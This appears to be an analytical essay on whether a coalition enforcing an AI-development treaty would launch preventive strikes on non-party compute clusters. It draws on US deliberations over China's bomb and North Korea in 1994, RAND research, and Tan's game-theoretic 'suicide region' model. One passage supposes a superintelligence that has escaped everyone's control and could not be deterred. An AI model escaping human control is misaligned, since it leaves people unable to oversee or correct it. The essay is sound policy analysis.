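Before China had a nuclear bomb, President Kennedy and his advisers discussed bombing its nuclear sites and sending in covert paramilitary teams, according to the National Security Archive (2001). In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attack, and found "no guarantee" that any would work. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) summarises this study and the debate that followed.

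Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case for restraint. In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (1964), he estimated that an attack would stop China's nuclear plants for four to five years at best. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. A more lasting result would have required destroying research laboratories, which looked like any other building from the air, and probably killing the scientists.

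He also doubted that American intelligence had found all the sites. It had identified what it believed were a plutonium reactor at Baotou and an unfinished enrichment plant at Lanzhou, and it suspected two other areas. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but the one China tested in October 1964 used uranium.

Johnson thought China was very unlikely to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, even if it had a few. It was more likely to seek a similar target, such as an Indian reactor if it was already fighting India, or to retaliate against Taiwan if Taiwanese forces had taken part. But American action could widen a war and bring in the Soviet Union. Even a threat would have a drawback, since China would respond by putting air defences around its nuclear plants.

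His paper describes a dilemma that an AI coalition would also face. An early attack was easier militarily, because once China had bombs, the United States would also have to hit its airfields and missile sites. But it was harder to justify, because China hadn't yet done anything with the weapons.

Some officials in Washington disagreed with him. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on one memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. But in September 1963 Bundy had told a Taiwanese general that he didn't want to provoke a "major conflict". He feared that an invasion of China would reunite Beijing and Moscow, which had fallen out.

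Bundy had also tried to discuss China with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, but the ambassador refused. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack and again preferred to explore joint action with Moscow. The Soviets still weren't interested, and China tested its bomb the following month.

Two of the reasons for not attacking China's nuclear program apply directly to AI. An attack would only have delayed the program, and nobody was sure where all the targets were. The third reason, that a nuclear China could be deterred, may not apply. Johnson judged that China would behave cautiously because the United States could devastate it in return. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) reports that an earlier State Department study also recommended relying on deterrence, and that it made preventive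 war against China largely irrelevant as an option. A coalition that believed MIRI's account would reject this reasoning for AI, because threats of retaliation would not deter a superintelligence that had escaped everyone's control.

### North Korea, 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five or six bombs. William Perry, the American defence secretary, had the Pentagon draw up a plan to bomb the site. He and his assistant Ashton Carter later wrote that they had been highly confident of destroying it without spreading radioactivity.

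The officials mainly feared the war that might follow. North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul. The journalist Don Oberdorfer reported in *The Two Koreas* (1997) that American commanders estimated the first 90 days of fighting would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers, not counting civilians.

The administration chose to seek sanctions first, though North Korea had said it would treat them as an act of war. Sanctions therefore required military reinforcements, and American officials worried that North Korea might attack before they arrived. On 16 June President Clinton was discussing the reinforcements with his advisers when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Carter said Kim Il Sung would freeze the programme and let inspectors stay.

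The two governments signed an agreement that October. North Korea stopped the reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new power reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

North Korea deterred the strike mainly with conventional weapons, though the CIA thought it might already have one or two nuclear bombs. Few states have a rival's capital within artillery range, so most states outside the treaty could not do the same. The crisis also shows that sanctions, which the MIRI drafts treat as a milder step to try before force, can make war more likely if the target has threatened to fight over them.

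### When would a government attack over AI?

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine whether states would go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They consider three scenarios and find the probability of war low in absolute terms, though they give no number. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

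The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the judgement about war, but its comparison is now about "preventive attacks", which do not necessarily lead to war.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the paper's four variables:

- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well each way of preventing the shift would work
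- what each would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

An attack is most likely when leaders expect that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state to get it will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and much less reason to attack.

A treaty would change these variables in both directions. Members that had stopped their own AI development would fall further behind if an outsider succeeded, so the expected shift in power would be larger. An attack on a weak state with one cluster would also be easier and more likely to work than an attack on a superpower. For both reasons, a coalition would be more tempted to attack than the United States or China is now. But a weak state is also less likely to reach AGI, and its rulers may have no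 quarrel with the coalition. Burdette and Demelash's assessment of "low" is therefore reassuring about today's great powers, but it can't be assumed to hold under a treaty that gives every member permission to attack.

According to Clark, the RAND paper recommends that AI developers disperse and harden their data centres to make attacks more difficult. That would help to keep the peace between superpowers. Under a treaty, however, the same measures would protect an illegal cluster from the coalition. They would reduce the risk of a preventive war by making the treaty harder to enforce.

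Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think either government might take a similar risk if it could see that the other's AI was improving itself explosively. They add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to end in war.

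### The "Suicide Region"

A mathematical model by the finance researcher David Tan gives a bleaker view. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two states racing to deploy AGI. The leader deploys it first. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains most of its value, V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. Deployment costs the leader I, and the follower gets a share S of the value if all goes well. The payoffs are

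leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines. When a state compares leading with following, the term cancels. If the winner takes everything, so that S = 0, leading is better than following whenever

V > I ÷ π

The size of the catastrophe doesn't appear. A state that counted the whole expected loss would deploy only if the leader's payoff was above zero, which requires

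V > (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. Within it, each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

For comparison, Tan gives a benchmark for a nuclear first strike. Here V* is the smallest gain that makes a strike worthwhile, I is its cost, D is the damage from retaliation, and p is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. A state that holds back survives and gets zero. So

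V* = (I + (1 − p) × D) ÷ p

With I = 1 and D = 100, a state with an even chance of disarming its enemy needs a gain of 102. The table also shows what happens if either retaliation or the AI catastrophe is twice as bad.

| Minimum gain that makes it worth going first | 50% chance of success | 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike, D = 100 | 102 | 12 |
| Nuclear strike, D = 200 | 202 | 23 |
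| AGI deployment, either value of D | 2 | 1.1 |

The nuclear formula is the same as the formula for a state that counts the whole expected loss from AGI. The only difference is that a state that waits is safe in the nuclear case, while in Tan's race it suffers the catastrophe anyway because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system. If each state could count on the other to wait, the AGI threshold would rise from 2 to 102.

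An inspected treaty is meant to make that possible. Tan acknowledges an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which cooperation is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first, and says his own model applies once the race is under way. His conclusion therefore fits rather poorly when an outsider faces a coalition that has really stopped, and much better when the outsider suspects that members are secretly continuing.

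The model can also show what the rush to finish might cost. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time:

π = 1 − e^(−λt)

where t is the time spent and λ is the rate of learning. If λ were 0.5 a year, an invented figure, two years of work would give a 63 per cent chance of a safe system. A government that cut the work to six months because it feared an air strike would have a 22 per cent chance.

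### A non-party that can strike back

Tan claims that an AI race has no credible second strike, because a state with a working AGI would completely dominate its rivals. This is doubtful if the rival has nuclear weapons. Suppose that it answers a successful deployment with a nuclear attack with probability q, and that the attack costs the leader R. If the leader would not launch such an attack itself after losing the race, its threshold becomes

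V > I ÷ π + q × R

With I = 1, π = 0.5 and R = 100, even a 10 per cent chance of retaliation raises the threshold from 2 to 12, and a 50 per cent chance raises it to 52. The size of a disaster matters again because the leader suffers this disaster only if it goes first.

Whether a state could still retaliate after AGI is deployed depends on what AGI can do. Some analysts fear it could find submarines and mobile missiles or build a missile defence that stops every missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these efforts even if a superintelligence led them, though nobody can test either claim yet.

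The coalition would face a simpler problem, because it would attack before any superintelligence existed. A nuclear-armed non-party would still have its whole arsenal, so Tan's nuclear benchmark describes the coalition's choice better than his model of the race does. Let p now be the chance that the target doesn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even at p = 0.9, with the same costs as before, stopping the cluster would have to be worth 12 times the cost of the operation.

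The target might not carry out a threat of nuclear retaliation, since doing so would risk its own destruction over a compute cluster. But even if the coalition were 99 per cent sure that the target would hold back, it would still be accepting a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, perhaps to delay the target's AI programme by months.

### Is it riskier to leave the project alone?

The benchmark gives restraint a value of zero, which Yudkowsky would dispute. If an unsupervised project is likely to kill everyone, leaving it alone is a greater gamble than risking a nuclear war. The disagreement can be put in one line. An attack reduces expected harm if

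a × h × k > w

where a is the chance that the project causes a catastrophe if left alone, h is the fraction of that chance an attack removes, k is how many times worse the catastrophe would be than the war, and w is the chance that the attack starts the war.

Someone who puts a at 50 per cent, h at one half and k at 10 gets 2.5, and would attack even if war was certain. For a small state unlikely to build a superintelligence, a might be 0.1 per cent. If an attack removes only a fifth of that because the state can rebuild, and k is still 10, the result is 0.002, so the attack makes sense only if the chance of war is below 0.2 per cent. Both sets of numbers are guesses, and people who agree on the logic can reach opposite conclusions by guessing differently.

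The values of a and w also tend to rise together. The states most capable of building a superintelligence have money, scientists and chip factories, and several of them have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. A coalition would therefore have the strongest reasons to attack where war was most likely.

History doesn't settle whether restraint is safer. China has had the bomb since 1964 without using it, though its test gave India a stronger reason to build one. North Korea is a better example for Yudkowsky's side, because the United States chose not to bomb its nuclear programme in 1994 and it now has dozens of warheads. But Clinton did make a deal that stopped North Korea's reactor for eight years, longer than Johnson thought bombing would have delayed China's programme. A coalition with similar time to negotiate would also have choices besides attacking or doing nothing.

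Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, compare deterrence with a third choice, trying to build AGI first. They argue that racing is in nobody's interest because it raises several risks that could each kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. One of these is preventive war, especially if the leading state can't credibly promise not to dominate the others. They prefer cooperation and "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures", which they think would bring most of the benefits with much smaller risks.

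The payoffs they use to make the case for racing help explain why deterrence and cooperation belong together. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore better for each state whatever the other does. A threat that adds an expected penalty to racing can change that, but the penalty must exceed 2 if the other state is racing and only 1 if it is holding back.

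Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact numbers seriously. Still, a coalition that visibly obeys its own limits could probably deter an outsider with a milder threat, which would also be less likely to start a war. Their argument supports deterrence over a race between great powers, but it gives much weaker support for bombing a small state that isn't close to AGI, because a war could then cause more harm than the state's AI project.

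### What the drafts' safeguards would close

The table shows how much three clauses of the MIRI drafts and the planned US–China channel for reporting AI incidents would help prevent escalation by each route.

| Safeguard | Retaliation by the target | Intervention by an ally | False intelligence | Rush to finish or hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published aims | Helps if the target believes them | Helps if the ally believes them | Lets others challenge the evidence afterwards | No help |
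| Conditions for stopping | Offers a way out | Gives the ally something to negotiate about | Little help to a state with no cluster to surrender | Helps only if the state can comply before an attack |
| No reprisals among members | No help | Closes it for allies inside the treaty | No help | No help |
| US–China channel | No help | Reduces confusion between the two | Lets them compare evidence | No help |

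Publishing the aims of an attack reassures the target only as far as the target trusts the attacker. In June 2025 the United States told Iran privately that it planned no further strikes and did not want to overthrow the government. Later that weekend Trump publicly asked why there shouldn't be a change of regime. The drafts also let an attacker delay its statement of aims for security reasons, so a nuclear-armed target might have to guess the purpose of an attack during the hours when a wrong guess would be most dangerous.

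The stopping conditions would give a guilty government a reason to negotiate, but an innocent one might be unable to meet them, just as Iraq in 2003 could not hand over weapons it no longer had. Under the drafts, the treaty's staff can end an attack by certifying that the prohibited activity has stopped. An innocent state could therefore in principle clear itself by admitting them, but it would be far better to offer it that chance before the bombing.

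A channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out the state most likely to misread an attack. Iran's warning before it fired on Al Udeid shows that a message between enemies can do much to limit escalation, even during a war. The coalition could set up a direct line to every non-party with a large cluster or nuclear weapons, and require both the United States and China to approve any attack on a nuclear-armed state. Neither measure would reveal much to a government trying to hide a project.

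None of these safeguards does much to keep a government from rushing to finish or hide its cluster. A government will slow down only if it thinks doing so makes an attack less likely, so the coalition would need to promise not to strike a site while inspectors had access to it. The drafts contain no such promise to non-parties. Many governments would also doubt such a promise, because Israel began bombing Iran on the day inspectors had planned to visit the new plant at Isfahan.
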